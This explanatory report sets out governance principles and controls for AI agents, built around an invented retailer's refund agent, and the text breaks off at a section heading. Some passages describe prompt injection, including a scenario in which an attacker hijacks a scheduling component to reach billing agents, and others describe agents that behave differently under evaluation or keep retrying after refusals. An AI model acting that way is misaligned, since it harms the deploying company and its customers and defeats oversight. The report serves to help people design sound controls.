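# Governance principles for AI agents: explainability, auditability, controllability, accountability and proportionality as design requirements

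## AI agents, the five principles and the frameworks that state them

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal, using other programs as its tools. A chatbot can explain a shop's returns policy, while an agent can look up a customer's order, approve a refund, issue it through the payment system and send the confirmation email.

Governments and standards bodies wrote many of their principles for responsible AI before agents became common, for systems that classify, predict or advise. The five that bear most directly on software that acts are proportionality, controllability, auditability, explainability and accountability. Few people object to these principles, but they are too abstract to build directly, so engineers have to translate them into features they can build and test, such as a spending limit, an off switch or a log.

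Companies are already using agents while that work continues. *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy paper from Inria Chile, the Chilean centre of France's national computer-science institute, draws on consultations with 30 companies across the G7 countries. About 35% of them had agents in production, but only 23% thought the technology stable enough for real-world use. The sample is small, but at least a few of those firms seem to be running agents they do not consider ready.

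### The parts of an agent

"Agentic AI" has no settled definition. Some authors use it only for groups of agents that work together, while others also use it for a single agent. Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the most practical description of an agent's components in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now in version 1.5.

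The example throughout is an invented online retailer, whose figures are also invented. Its agent reads orders, issues refunds and emails customers. The retailer is both the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to use) and the principal (the party on whose behalf the agent acts). A software firm, the developer, built the agent. A third company, the model developer, made the underlying model.

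That model, which makes the choices, is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Its instructions, written in ordinary language, set out the agent's role and limits, such as a rule that customers may return goods within 30 days. Memory holds what the agent may need from earlier in the exchange or from earlier months. The model's training lets it plan, meaning it can write out the steps a task needs. The tools are the order database, the payment system and the mail server, and each request to one of them is a tool call. Protocols such as the Model Context Protocol give agents a standard format for communicating with tools and with one another.

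In version 1.5 IMDA added controls and logging to this list of core components. Controls include limits on what the agent may see or change, filters that monitor its behaviour, and requirements that a person approve an action. Logging records what the agent did. With this addition, an agent without limits or records no longer counts as a finished product.

Suppose a customer emails to say that a €40 lamp arrived broken. A program passes the email and the instructions to the model. The model writes a request to look up the order, the program runs the request, and the result goes back to the model as text. The model then writes a request for a refund, the payment system pays, and the model drafts a reply. The model produces only text, and ordinary software turns that text into a payment. Many of the controls worth having operate between the request and the payment, where there is room for an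 enforcement point, a program outside the model that allows, refuses or holds each tool call.

The retailer could also split the job among several agents. IMDA describes three common arrangements: agents that work one after another, a supervisor that calls specialist agents as tools, and a "swarm" whose members work at the same time and hand tasks to each other. Authority then passes along a delegation chain, from the retailer to one agent, then to the next. The agents may also work against each other. In one of IMDA's examples, a support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold.

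### Action-space and autonomy

The two main factors in judging how risky an agent is are its action-space and its autonomy. Its action-space is the set of actions that its tools and permissions let it take. Its autonomy is the degree to which it chooses its own steps without a human deciding for it.

An agent's action-space depends on which systems it can reach and whether it can change them or only read from them. An agent confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, cannot damage anything outside it. One that can write to the company's databases can do damage there, and one with access to outside services can do damage outside the company. "Computer use" agents, which operate a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, have the largest action-space. They can do nearly anything an employee at the same desk could, without anyone having to build a tool for it first.

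Autonomy depends on the instructions and on the people around the agent. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure has little left to decide, while an agent told to use its judgement has a lot. On the human side, IMDA distinguishes four levels of involvement:

- a person approves every action;
- a person approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time;
- a person approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount;
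- nobody approves anything in advance, though someone may audit the actions afterwards.

An agent's action-space and its autonomy can vary independently. The retailer could give its agent full access to the payment system but have a clerk confirm every refund, which is a large action-space with little autonomy. Or it could let the agent decide for itself which orders to read but not let it change any, which is a small action-space with a lot of autonomy. Engineers who treat an agent's power as a single quantity tend to miss the easy fix, which is often to remove a tool the agent never needed.

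IMDA adopts the usual formula for risk, which combines the likelihood that something goes wrong with the impact if it does. Write access, sensitive data and irreversible actions raise the impact, and these mostly belong to action-space. Autonomy and complicated tasks raise the likelihood because they make the agent's behaviour harder to predict. IMDA lists access to external systems under both impact and likelihood. An agent can leak data through an external connection, and outsiders can use the same connection to attack the agent.

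### What changes when software acts

When a system only advises, someone has to read the advice before anything happens, and even a tired, hurried reader is a safeguard. A system with a payment tool can send money without anyone checking first, unless the developer requires a person to approve the payment.

Suppose the retailer's agent issues 10,000 refunds a month, 9,900 of €40 and 100 of €2,000, and 1% of each group go to customers who were not owed the money. The 99 small mistakes cost €3,960 and the one large mistake costs €2,000, for a total of €5,960 a month. If the agent only suggested refunds, a clerk would catch some of the mistakes. Because it issues them itself, all 100 payments have already left the account. The retailer may recover some of the money, but it cannot unsend the emails.

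An agent's early mistakes can also grow, because each step builds on the one before. In IMDA's example, an invented inventory figure leads to orders that are far too large or too small. Speed makes this worse, because an agent can finish a series of wrong actions before anyone monitoring it notices the first.

Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide a command in an email or a web page that the model may obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The result may be an embarrassing answer from a chatbot, but an agent also has permissions that the attacker can misuse. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) describe a hypothetical case similar to the retailer's in *Careful adoption of agentic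 AI services* (2026). A company lets an agent handle customer-support tickets and adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its permissions. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions that it checked only at start-up, and the attacker moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The same agencies point out that agents are hard to check by repeating a test. An agent may act differently on an identical request because the model's output is partly random or because something in its memory or surroundings has changed. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will act later than it would be for ordinary software, which an auditor can expect to give the same result each time it runs on the same input.

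IMDA says that the established principles still apply but that organisations must translate them for agents. It also concedes that people cannot continuously watch every agent's work once there is a lot of it. That seems right, and it means organisations cannot rely on having a person approve every action.

### The five principles

Proportionality means the freedom an agent gets, and the strength of the controls on it, match the harm it could do. Controllability means people can limit, redirect and stop an agent and, where possible, reverse what it has done. Auditability means authorised people can reconstruct what the agent did and check it against the rules. Explainability means the people who oversee an agent, or are affected by its decisions, can understand why it acted as it did. Accountability means an identifiable person or organisation must answer for the agent's actions and put right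 any harm they cause.

Auditability, explainability and accountability are different principles, though people often confuse them. Suppose an agent wrongly refunds a customer €2,000. If the records show that it opened the order, read two emails and called the payment tool at 14:02 without approval, the retailer can reconstruct what happened. It may still not know whether the agent misread the returns policy or followed a hidden instruction in one of the emails. Even if an investigator finds that the email was the cause, somebody must bear the €2,000 loss, and neither the log nor the explanation determines whether that is the retailer, the developer or the employee who switched off the approval step.

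Each principle can be met without the others. A company may keep flawless logs that nobody has a duty to read. A court may hold a retailer liable for a payment that no one can explain. An agent can also give a fluent reason for its action that had nothing to do with what produced it, and anyone who did not check would mistake this for explainability.

Proportionality determines how much the retailer should build to meet each of the other four principles for a €40 refund, and how much for a €2,000 one. It also covers whether to use an agent at all. IMDA notes that fixed, rule-based workflows suit some tasks better, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

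### Other names for the same things

Some of these five words do not appear in the frameworks. The fullest list made for agents has ten principles. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set it out in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Six of the ten overlap with the five used here: auditability, legibility, interruptibility, least privilege, human oversight and traceable identity. Under the other four, developers and deployers should test an agent before release, harden it against attack, keep groups of agents stable, and check that a running agent still behaves as it did when it was approved.

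Auditability is on that list under its own name. Legibility is explainability. Like this section, the companion report treats auditability as the ability to reconstruct what an agent did and explainability as the ability to understand it. Interruptibility, the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent, is a large part of controllability. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs, is also part of controllability. Human oversight is the part of controllability in which a person makes the decision. Traceable identity supports both auditability and accountability by giving each agent its own verifiable identifier, so that investigators can tell which agent acted and on whose authority.

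Accountability and proportionality are not among the ten, but both appear throughout the explanations. Bengio and colleagues want records so that people can hold agents' operators to account, and they want release criteria that get stricter with an agent's autonomy and the sensitivity of its work. The five principles, in turn, omit resistance to attack, the stability of groups of agents, privacy and fairness, so an agent could satisfy all five and still treat some customers worse than others.

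Of these names, "traceability" is used least consistently. The OECD places it under accountability in its AI Principles, while the European Commission's expert group placed it under transparency in 2019. Inria Chile defines it jointly with explainability, as the ability "to reconstruct and understand" what a system produced. Here it counts as part of auditability because auditors work from a trace, the ordered record of an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and recorded reasoning.

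Writing for business readers in the opinion piece *Agentic AI Governance Doesn't Have to Be Complicated*, Glassman (2026), an adviser to retail companies, reduces every serious framework to four questions: what an agent may do, who answers for it, how someone can stop it, and how the business proves all this. The list is a decent checklist for a board, but it leaves out explanation, which a customer who has been refused a refund will ask for first.

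### From a principle to evidence

To turn a principle into something a company can build, the developer first derives a requirement from it, which is a statement about the system that a test could show to be false. The developer then puts in place a control, which is a technical or organisational measure that meets the requirement, and finally gathers evidence that the control works.

The principle that "humans stay in control" becomes a requirement when it is written as "the agent cannot pay out €2,000 unless an employee has approved it." Adding this rule to the agent's instructions is a poor control, because the model may stop following it or an attacker may manipulate the model into ignoring it. For this reason, in a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works through chat apps, IMDA advises companies to enforce approvals in the surrounding system where they can. An enforcement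 point in front of the payment system does not depend on how the model interprets its instructions. To gather evidence that the control works, a tester gets the agent to request a €2,000 refund without approval, in several ways, and checks that no money moves.

The table does the same once for each principle.

| Principle | Requirement for the refund agent | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
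| Proportionality | A €2,000 refund gets a stricter check than a €40 refund | The enforcement point sorts refunds by amount and holds the large ones | Test refunds of both sizes end up in the right queue |
| Controllability | An employee can stop all refunds at once | A switch outside the agent's reach cuts its access to the payment system | A timed drill while the agent is busy |
| Auditability | An outsider can rebuild any refund from the records | The system writes a trace to storage that the agent cannot alter | An auditor picks refunds at random and rebuilds them from the trace alone |
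| Explainability | A refused customer gets the reason that decided the case | The system builds the reason from the rule and the order data it applied | Testers change the order data and see whether decision and reason change with it |
| Accountability | One named employee answers for each refund | A register ties the agent's identity to an owner and a complaints address | Test complaints reach the owner and get an answer |

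Companies most often skip the last column. A policy document can fill the first three without anyone having touched the system.

### The frameworks and their legal force

The ten documents that matter most here differ considerably in kind. The OECD's AI Principles and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence are political commitments by states. UNESCO's text includes proportionality as a named principle, in the older sense that the use of AI should not go beyond what a legitimate aim requires. An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which shaped the vocabulary of the law that followed.

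Two other frameworks are tools for organisations. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from NIST, the US standards institute, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages AI. Both are voluntary, although customers may demand an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. That standard covers the company's processes, so a certificate does not prove that a given agent is safe.

The documents written for agents all date from 2026. Singapore's minister for digital development launched IMDA's framework in Davos in January. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as guidance under which humans remain "ultimately accountable". The US cyber agency, CISA (2026), announced the Five Eyes guidance on 1 May. The companion report of Bengio and colleagues followed in July, and its contributors call their findings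 exploratory. They also describe a 2026 implementation guide on AI agents from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which calls for a central platform where anyone checking an agent could look up its developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates.

| Framework | Date | Legal force | Which of the five appear in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019, revised 2024 | Non-binding commitment by states | Explainability and accountability by name; auditability as traceability; controllability as the ability to override |
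| UNESCO Recommendation | 2021 | Non-binding commitment by states | All five, with controllability as human oversight |
| EU expert group's ethics guidelines | 2019 | Voluntary | Accountability, auditability and explainability by name; controllability as human oversight; proportionality in passing |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 2023 | Voluntary | Explainability and accountability by name; controllability as the ability to deactivate |
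| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Voluntary standard with certification | Accountability through assigned roles; auditability through internal audits |
| EU AI Act | In force 2024, amended 2026 | Binding law with fines | Auditability as record-keeping; controllability as human oversight; explainability as transparency and a right to explanation; proportionality through risk classes; accountability through duties on named parties |
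| Singapore's framework (IMDA) | January 2026; version 1.5 in May, updated June | Guidance | Accountability by name; controllability as limits and approvals; auditability as traceability and logging; proportionality as risk-based autonomy |
| Singapore Consensus companion report (Bengio and colleagues) | July 2026 | None; expert synthesis | Auditability by name; explainability as legibility; controllability as interruptibility, least privilege and human oversight |
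| Cyberspace Administration of China's guide on agents | 2026 | Government guide | Accountability, through the central register |
| Five Eyes guidance (Australian Signals Directorate) | May 2026 | Guidance | Accountability by name; auditability as logging and auditing; controllability as human control points; explainability as interpretability tools; proportionality as phased deployment |

The EU AI Act is the only statute in the table, and its most relevant duties, those for "high-risk" systems, do not apply yet. Companies had expected the first of them to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Official Journal published the law on 24 July and that it took effect on 27 July. Under the new schedule in Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026),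 the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

These dates still stood on 20 November 2026, when the law directory Legal 500 published *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Legislators postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Legal 500 warns companies against counting on another extension, because legislators chose fixed dates instead of tying the start to the arrival of the standards. A high-risk system already on the market before its date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This test will be hard to apply to agents,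 because developers often replace the underlying model and it is not obvious when a new model amounts to a significant design change.

The Annex III rules cover a recruitment agent that ranks applicants but not the retailer's refund agent, because customer refunds are not on the list. The Act's transparency rule has applied to the refund agent since 2 August 2026, so customers must be told that they are dealing with an AI system.

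## Proportionality: matching controls to the risk of each action

Proportionality comes first among the five principles because it determines how strong the other four need to be. Lawyers use the word for a test of whether someone can justify a measure that burdens other people, while engineers use it for scaling controls to risk. The legal meaning matters earlier, before anyone has built the agent.

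### The legal test, and whether to use an agent

Prussian courts developed the proportionality test in the nineteenth century to limit police powers, and European courts now apply versions of it to many kinds of state action. Once an authority has named a legitimate aim, the court asks whether the measure is suitable (it helps to achieve the aim), necessary (nothing less intrusive would work as well) and balanced (its benefit outweighs the burden on the people affected). A measure must meet all three requirements. The test binds public authorities directly and applies to private companies mainly through statutes, above all data protection law.

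Suppose the retailer wants its agent to read every customer's old emails for signs of refund fraud. This is suitable if the emails help identify fraud, but unnecessary if order data and refund history work just as well. Even if the emails add something, the retailer still has to weigh catching a few more fraudsters against intruding on thousands of honest customers.

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation applies similar reasoning to AI under the heading "Proportionality and Do No Harm". UNESCO's member states agreed that anyone who uses AI should be able to justify both using it and the method they choose. The method should fit a legitimate aim and the context, respect human rights, and be based on sound science. A human should make the final decision when it is hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. The member states also ruled out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

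Necessity is usually the hardest part of the test for agents to pass, because ordinary software is often a less risky alternative. According to the World Economic Forum's playbook *AI Agents in Action* (2026), an agent makes sense when a company can describe the goal and the limits but cannot write down the steps in advance. If it can write down every step, simple automation is more predictable and easier to maintain.

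Much of the retailer's work fails this test. When a customer returns an unopened lamp within 30 days, a few lines of code can approve the refund. A rambling email about a flickering lamp is harder to handle with fixed steps, so a model is useful there. The retailer could let the model read the email and fill in a form, then leave the decision and the payment to fixed code. The retailer would keep most of the benefit, and the agent would no longer need the payment tool.

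A company that skips the legal question can build excellent controls around an agent it should never have built. The legal test weighs a measure's burden on the people it affects. The engineering version mostly weighs the cost of controls to the company, so it is easy to misuse as an excuse for doing less.

### How the frameworks grade risk

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It prohibits a few practices, places heavy duties on high-risk uses, requires disclosure for systems such as chatbots and leaves most others alone. For high-risk systems, the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The article gives no scale, so the maker of a high-risk agent has to work out what "commensurate" means when the agent makes thousands of decisions a day.

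Article 14 also contains a case where the two meanings of proportionality conflict. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Proportionality then relieves the authority of a control, even though a person who is falsely matched may face arrest.

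Singapore's framework has no such classes. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) draws this contrast, noting that Singapore instead lists the kinds of harm an agent can cause, such as erroneous or unauthorised actions. (It wrongly attaches the EU classes to general-purpose AI, for which the Act has a separate chapter.) For grading a use case, IMDA lists factors that raise the impact or the likelihood of harm. Besides the powers and autonomy of the agent, they include:

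- how much error the field tolerates, which is less for payments than for summaries of internal meetings;
- whether the agent has a lasting memory in which sensitive data can build up;
- whether an action sets off obligations, such as a contract or a sale, that make it hard to undo;
- whether an outside supplier runs the agent, which limits what the deployer can see and control;
- how many agents interact, since their combined behaviour is harder to predict.

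IMDA attaches no weights to these factors, so two companies could grade the same agent differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) offers a more mechanical procedure, developed at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. It grades an agent by its capabilities, meaning the kinds of action it can carry out on its own, rather than by its tools. Many search tools give an agent the same capability, while a single connection to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, gives it several. Rules for each tool would also go out of date quickly.

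The refund agent's capabilities would include business transactions, official communication and data management. Each capability comes with a list of known risks. The company scores each risk from 1 to 5 on impact and on likelihood, and sets a minimum for each of the two scores. Risks that reach both minimums need controls. Every company must adopt some of these controls and should adopt or adapt others, while the rest are recommended only for high-risk systems.

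Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical agents. One searches the web and writes reports. Of its 38 possible risks, 10 meet the company's minimum scores of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and these call for 17 controls. The other agent builds web apps for people who cannot program. Of its 48 possible risks, 25 meet the second company's minimums of 3 for both impact and likelihood. A lower likelihood minimum can retain more risks, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the second agent's greater powers.

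Separate minimums also have a serious flaw, which is that they can filter out rare catastrophes. Under the first company's settings, a risk that scores 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood drops off the list, while one that scores 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood stays on it. A company could fix this by keeping every risk with the top impact score, however unlikely. Khoo and colleagues leave checking their risks and controls against evidence to future work.

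In the World Economic Forum's approach, the grade changes over time. Its white paper *AI Agents in Action* (2025) introduced "progressive" governance and classified agents by role, autonomy, predictability and context. The Forum's later article *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) describes safeguards that expand with an agent's scope, and treats autonomy and permissions as settings a company can adjust. The 2026 playbook turns this into a written authorisation for each deployment, in which the risk tier determines the minimum oversight and the evidence required before launch.

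### Grading the use case and grading the action

Companies need to grade the risk of both the whole use case and each action. The use-case grade determines how much testing an agent needs, who approves it and how often someone reviews it. The action grade determines whether the agent may go ahead, must wait for a person or may not act at all. A use-case grade isn't enough on its own because it doesn't change with each action. For example, a recruitment agent that ranks applicants stays in the EU's high-risk class even when it books a meeting room, and the refund agent stays outside that class even when it pays out €2,000.

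The World Economic Forum classifies actions as permitted, conditional or prohibited. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company and one of IMDA's case studies, uses a similar scheme for its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check it.

| Tier at Dayos | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
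|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

The scheme is clear, but the first tier looks too generous. Dayos rates password resets as low in severity and fully reversible, but attackers have long taken over accounts by tricking help desks into resetting passwords. An engineer can reset the password again, but the attacker will still know what was in the account. When a company scores reversibility, it should consider whether it can reverse the consequences, which is often harder than reversing the action.

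CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, sets permissions by type of action. It can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, which lasts until the session ends. Approval to run a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, lasts for the whole project or for that command. This seems backwards, since shell commands can do far more damage than edits. Tencent compensates with a monitor that can require new approval for a suspicious command, even if the user has already approved a similar one.

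Some schemes sort agents into tiers by their level of autonomy. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes five levels modelled on British law for self-driving vehicles. At level 1 an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and at level 5 it decides and acts with little human involvement. Interface designed the levels mainly to help courts decide who is liable, but argues that they could also shape risk-based rules. The drug company MSD (Merck in the United States) already uses five levels internally. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those near the top have their technical design examined. MSD is also building software to enforce its rules on agents as they run, and wants it in place before enabling the higher levels.

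Autonomy is a reasonable basis for tiers because people catch fewer mistakes when they make fewer of the decisions. But it works badly alone, because an agent with little autonomy can still have a large action space. Interface and MSD both include access or permissions in their levels, which helps, but a single number then doesn't show whether an agent scored high because of its autonomy or because of its access or permissions.

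### When a human check is worth its cost

A tier still has to say which actions need a person's approval. The following rule is an illustration, with figures as fictional as the retailer. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the error and *c* the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is *p × L*. With a review, the retailer pays *c* and still expects to lose *p × (1 − d) × L* through errors that the reviewer misses. The review is worth its cost when

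*p × L × d > c*

As before, 1% of refunds are wrong (*p* = 0.01). Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the errors (*d* = 0.8) and a review costs €3. Dividing €3 by 0.01 × 0.8 gives a threshold of €375. The agent should send refunds above that amount to a person and pay smaller ones itself.

Reviewing the month's 100 refunds of €2,000 costs €300 and saves €1,600. Reviewing the 9,900 refunds of €40 costs €29,700 and saves €3,168. The table compares the retailer's options.

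| Policy | Cost of reviews per month | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | €0 | €5,960 | €5,960 |
| Review the 100 large refunds | €300 | €4,360 | €4,660 |
| Review all 10,000 refunds | €30,000 | €1,192 | €31,192 |

Reviewing every request costs more than five times as much as reviewing none, and a clerk with 10,000 requests to approve is unlikely to keep catching 80% of the errors.

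Reviewers also wrongly refuse some valid refunds. If they refuse 1% of them, and each refusal costs the retailer €50 in complaints and lost business, every review costs about 50 cents more and the threshold rises to about €437. The rule can include such costs if someone has measured them.

### Where the rule breaks down

Even when the retailer reviews every large refund, it still loses €3,960 a month to mistakes on small ones. No single €40 refund justifies a €3 check, so a rule that assesses each refund separately lets all of them through. A fraudster who discovers the threshold can also request €374 a day and collect €3,740 in ten days without any review.

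The retailer therefore needs cumulative caps, which limit the total an agent may pay out over a period or to one person. It could apply the €375 threshold to each customer's running total for the month, so that the fraudster's second request goes to a clerk. It could also cap the agent's total payments at €20,000 a day. Small refunds normally come to about €13,200 a day, so this cap would leave room for a busy day and still stop an agent that had begun paying everyone who wrote in. Caps do not reduce the ordinary 1% of errors. To reduce them, the retailer has to find out why they happen, for instance by having a clerk examine a random sample.

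Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong and another of IMDA's case studies, puts this kind of cap on its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the whole bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware outside the agent blocks any transfer above that ceiling. The World Economic Forum recommends spending caps and rate limits also because an agent stuck in a loop can run up large bills for the use of its own model.

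The rule also requires *L* in euros, and some harms can't sensibly be priced. The retailer can estimate the cost of a wrong refund, but not of an email that gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner, or of a pattern of refusing refunds to people with foreign names. Even when a harm can be priced, the retailer will tend to count only its own losses. When the agent wrongly refuses a €40 refund, the customer loses €40 and the retailer records a saving.

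For harms like these, a company should prohibit the action or always require a person's decision, regardless of the calculated risk. Dayos does this with its third tier. Lawmakers do it too. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts the EU's precautionary bans on biometric mass surveillance with the voluntary guidelines the United States relies on. The retailer could bar its agent from sending one customer's details to another and remove the agent's access to addresses it does not need.

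Nobody knows *p* for a new agent, and the threshold depends heavily on it. The threshold falls to €75 at an error rate of 5% and rises to €3,750 at 0.1%, where the retailer would not review even its largest refunds. Tests before launch help, but customers write more unusual emails than testers do. A fixed *p* also makes little sense under attack, because an attacker who finds a prompt injection that works will use it repeatedly. The errors then arrive together, so the average error rate is a poor guide to how much the retailer could lose in a day. The same applies to a company with many agents built on one model, since a single weakness may affect all of them at once.

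Even a well-measured tier goes out of date. Suppose the developer adds a tool that lets the refund agent change a customer's bank details. The refunds are no larger, but the agent can now send them to the wrong account. A new underlying model may change *p* without any visible change to the agent. IMDA advises companies to define in advance which changes trigger a review. The World Economic Forum wants a fresh authorisation after incidents and whenever an agent's scope, tools, permissions or setting change. This is sensible but expensive for companies that update their agents every week, and many will be tempted to classify their changes as minor.

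### Should agents earn their autonomy?

When *p* is unknown, a company can start with tight controls and loosen them as the agent proves reliable. The World Economic Forum calls this an "earned approach". A new agent starts with few permissions and compulsory checkpoints. It gets more freedom only after it has been stable in real use and passed a "promotion gate", a set of required results that the company chose in advance. Stability Solutions, a data company in IMDA's case studies, has employees vet outside messages before they reach its first customer-facing agent, and expects to drop this check as the agent becomes safer and more reliable.

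A company that fixes its controls at launch has to guess how much oversight the agent needs, and will either run unnecessary reviews for years or give too much freedom to an agent it barely knows. Reviews in the first months produce the data needed to apply the approval rule. Gradual release also limits the damage from early surprises, and promotion gates set in advance make it harder for an impatient manager to remove a safeguard because the agent seems fine.

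The case against starts with how slowly evidence builds up for high-stakes actions. With the figures above, reviewing a €2,000 refund stops being worthwhile once *p* falls below about 0.19%. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low, the retailer would need about 1,600 large refunds in a row without an error. At 100 a month, that takes 16 months, and the developer will probably have replaced the underlying model by then. For a €40 refund, review is not worth its cost if *p* is below about 9.4%, which some 30 error-free refunds are enough to show. The agent handles that many in a few hours. A clean record can therefore quickly justify dropping review for small refunds, but hardly ever for large ones.

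An agent's good conduct on one kind of action also doesn't prove much about its conduct on another. An employer has some reason to trust a human clerk with large sums after the clerk has been honest with small ones, because the clerk has a reputation and a job to lose. The World Economic Forum compares introducing an agent to taking on a new employee, but it concedes that agents lack moral responsibility and don't care about their reputation. Months of good conduct without an attack are also little evidence of how the agent will cope with one.

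The agent may also behave better when someone is checking. Bengio and colleagues describe "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, as a growing problem for safety testing. The World Economic Forum also warns testers to allow for deceptive behaviour. If an agent acts differently under review, its record under review is poor evidence of how it will act once the reviews stop. This is the most serious objection, because it cannot be resolved by collecting more data of the same kind.

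Companies also tend not to reverse a promotion. When a company stops reviewing an agent's work, it saves money immediately but loses its main source of information about errors. If *p* then rises, nobody may notice for months, especially if the company also keeps less detailed records for the lighter tier. To restore the reviews, the company has to hire people again and admit that the promotion was a mistake.

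On balance, earned autonomy works well for frequent, cheap and truly reversible actions, but poorly for rare or irreversible ones. The retailer should therefore promote its agent for one type of action at a time and let each promotion lapse when the model or the tools change. Prohibited actions should stay prohibited however long the agent's record is. A clerk should also keep checking a random sample of refunds, chosen so that the agent cannot predict which ones. At €3 each, 200 checks a month cost €600 and give the retailer a chance to notice a rising error rate.

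## Controllability: limiting, stopping and reversing an agent

The retailer's €375 review threshold and €20,000 daily cap work only if a program blocks payments that break them. Controllability also requires a switch to stop the agent in cases the limits miss, and ways to undo what it did before someone stopped it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026; funded by Microsoft) explains why agents are harder to control than earlier software. The user sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, a freedom the paper calls "solution autonomy". Regulators have mostly assumed that a company's staff can foresee what its systems will do and keep control of them, and solution autonomy weakens both assumptions. A retailer whose agent settles complaints about damaged goods cannot list in advance everything the agent might try, but it can still decide which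 attempts take effect.

### One refund, step by step

A customer writes that a €40 lamp, order 1873, arrived broken. The model responds with a refund request that gives the order number, the amount and the card. Before any money moves, the enforcement point checks three things:

- **Permission.** May this agent issue refunds for this task, right now, or has someone switched refunds off?
- **Amount.** Does order 1873 belong to the customer who wrote in, did it cost at least €40 after any earlier refunds, and will the money go back to the card that paid?
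- **Budget.** Does the refund keep the customer under €375 for the month and the agent under €20,000 for the day?

The enforcement point then allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a clerk. If it allows the call, the payment system pays and returns a confirmation number. In each case, the model receives the outcome as text and chooses its next step.

A refusal should include the reason, because the model can often use it. In tests of the Omega system, reported in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), researchers planted malicious text in what the agents read. Agents with a policy check completed more of their real tasks than hijacked agents without one, because the refusals steered the model back to its task. But *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) observes that an agent may keep retrying after a refusal, where a person would read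 the error and stop. This can happen even when the refusal includes a reason, so the enforcement point needs to limit attempts as well as payments.

Timing causes subtler errors. Suppose the day's total stands at €19,970 and two refunds of €25 arrive together. Each passes the check on its own, but paying both would break the cap. To prevent this, the enforcement point has to check the budget and reserve the money in a single step. A clerk might also refund order 1873 by hand in the seconds between the check and the payment, so the payment system should recheck the order before paying, but it shouldn't refuse just because something has changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) distinguishes changes that invalidate an action from changes that don't matter to it. For example, another refund on the same order invalidates the request, but a new phone number for the customer does not.

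The guarantee also has conditions. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual preprint by an IBM architect, lists the main ones: a correct enforcement point must sit on every path to an action, its keys must be intact, and the action carried out must be identical to the one it verified. If the refund agent can also log in to the payment provider's website, it can pay without passing the check. If the enforcement point approves 40 euros and a later program sends 40 pounds, the payment sent was never checked.

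Many developers put their checks inside the agent's own program. Oswal and Cadeddu consider this the weakest arrangement, because a fault in the program can also disable the check, and the team that maintains the agent can loosen the check when it updates the program. Network rules can let the agent reach the payment service but cannot control which payments it makes there. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which builds an external enforcement point, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. It is still sound, and it matches what IMDA recommends.

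Even a perfect enforcement point cannot verify whether the lamp was broken. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out that a call can be within the agent's permissions while the evidence behind it is out of date or of unknown origin. Permission checks limit what a mistaken or deceived agent can do, but the retailer needs another way to find the mistakes.

### How strictly a control binds

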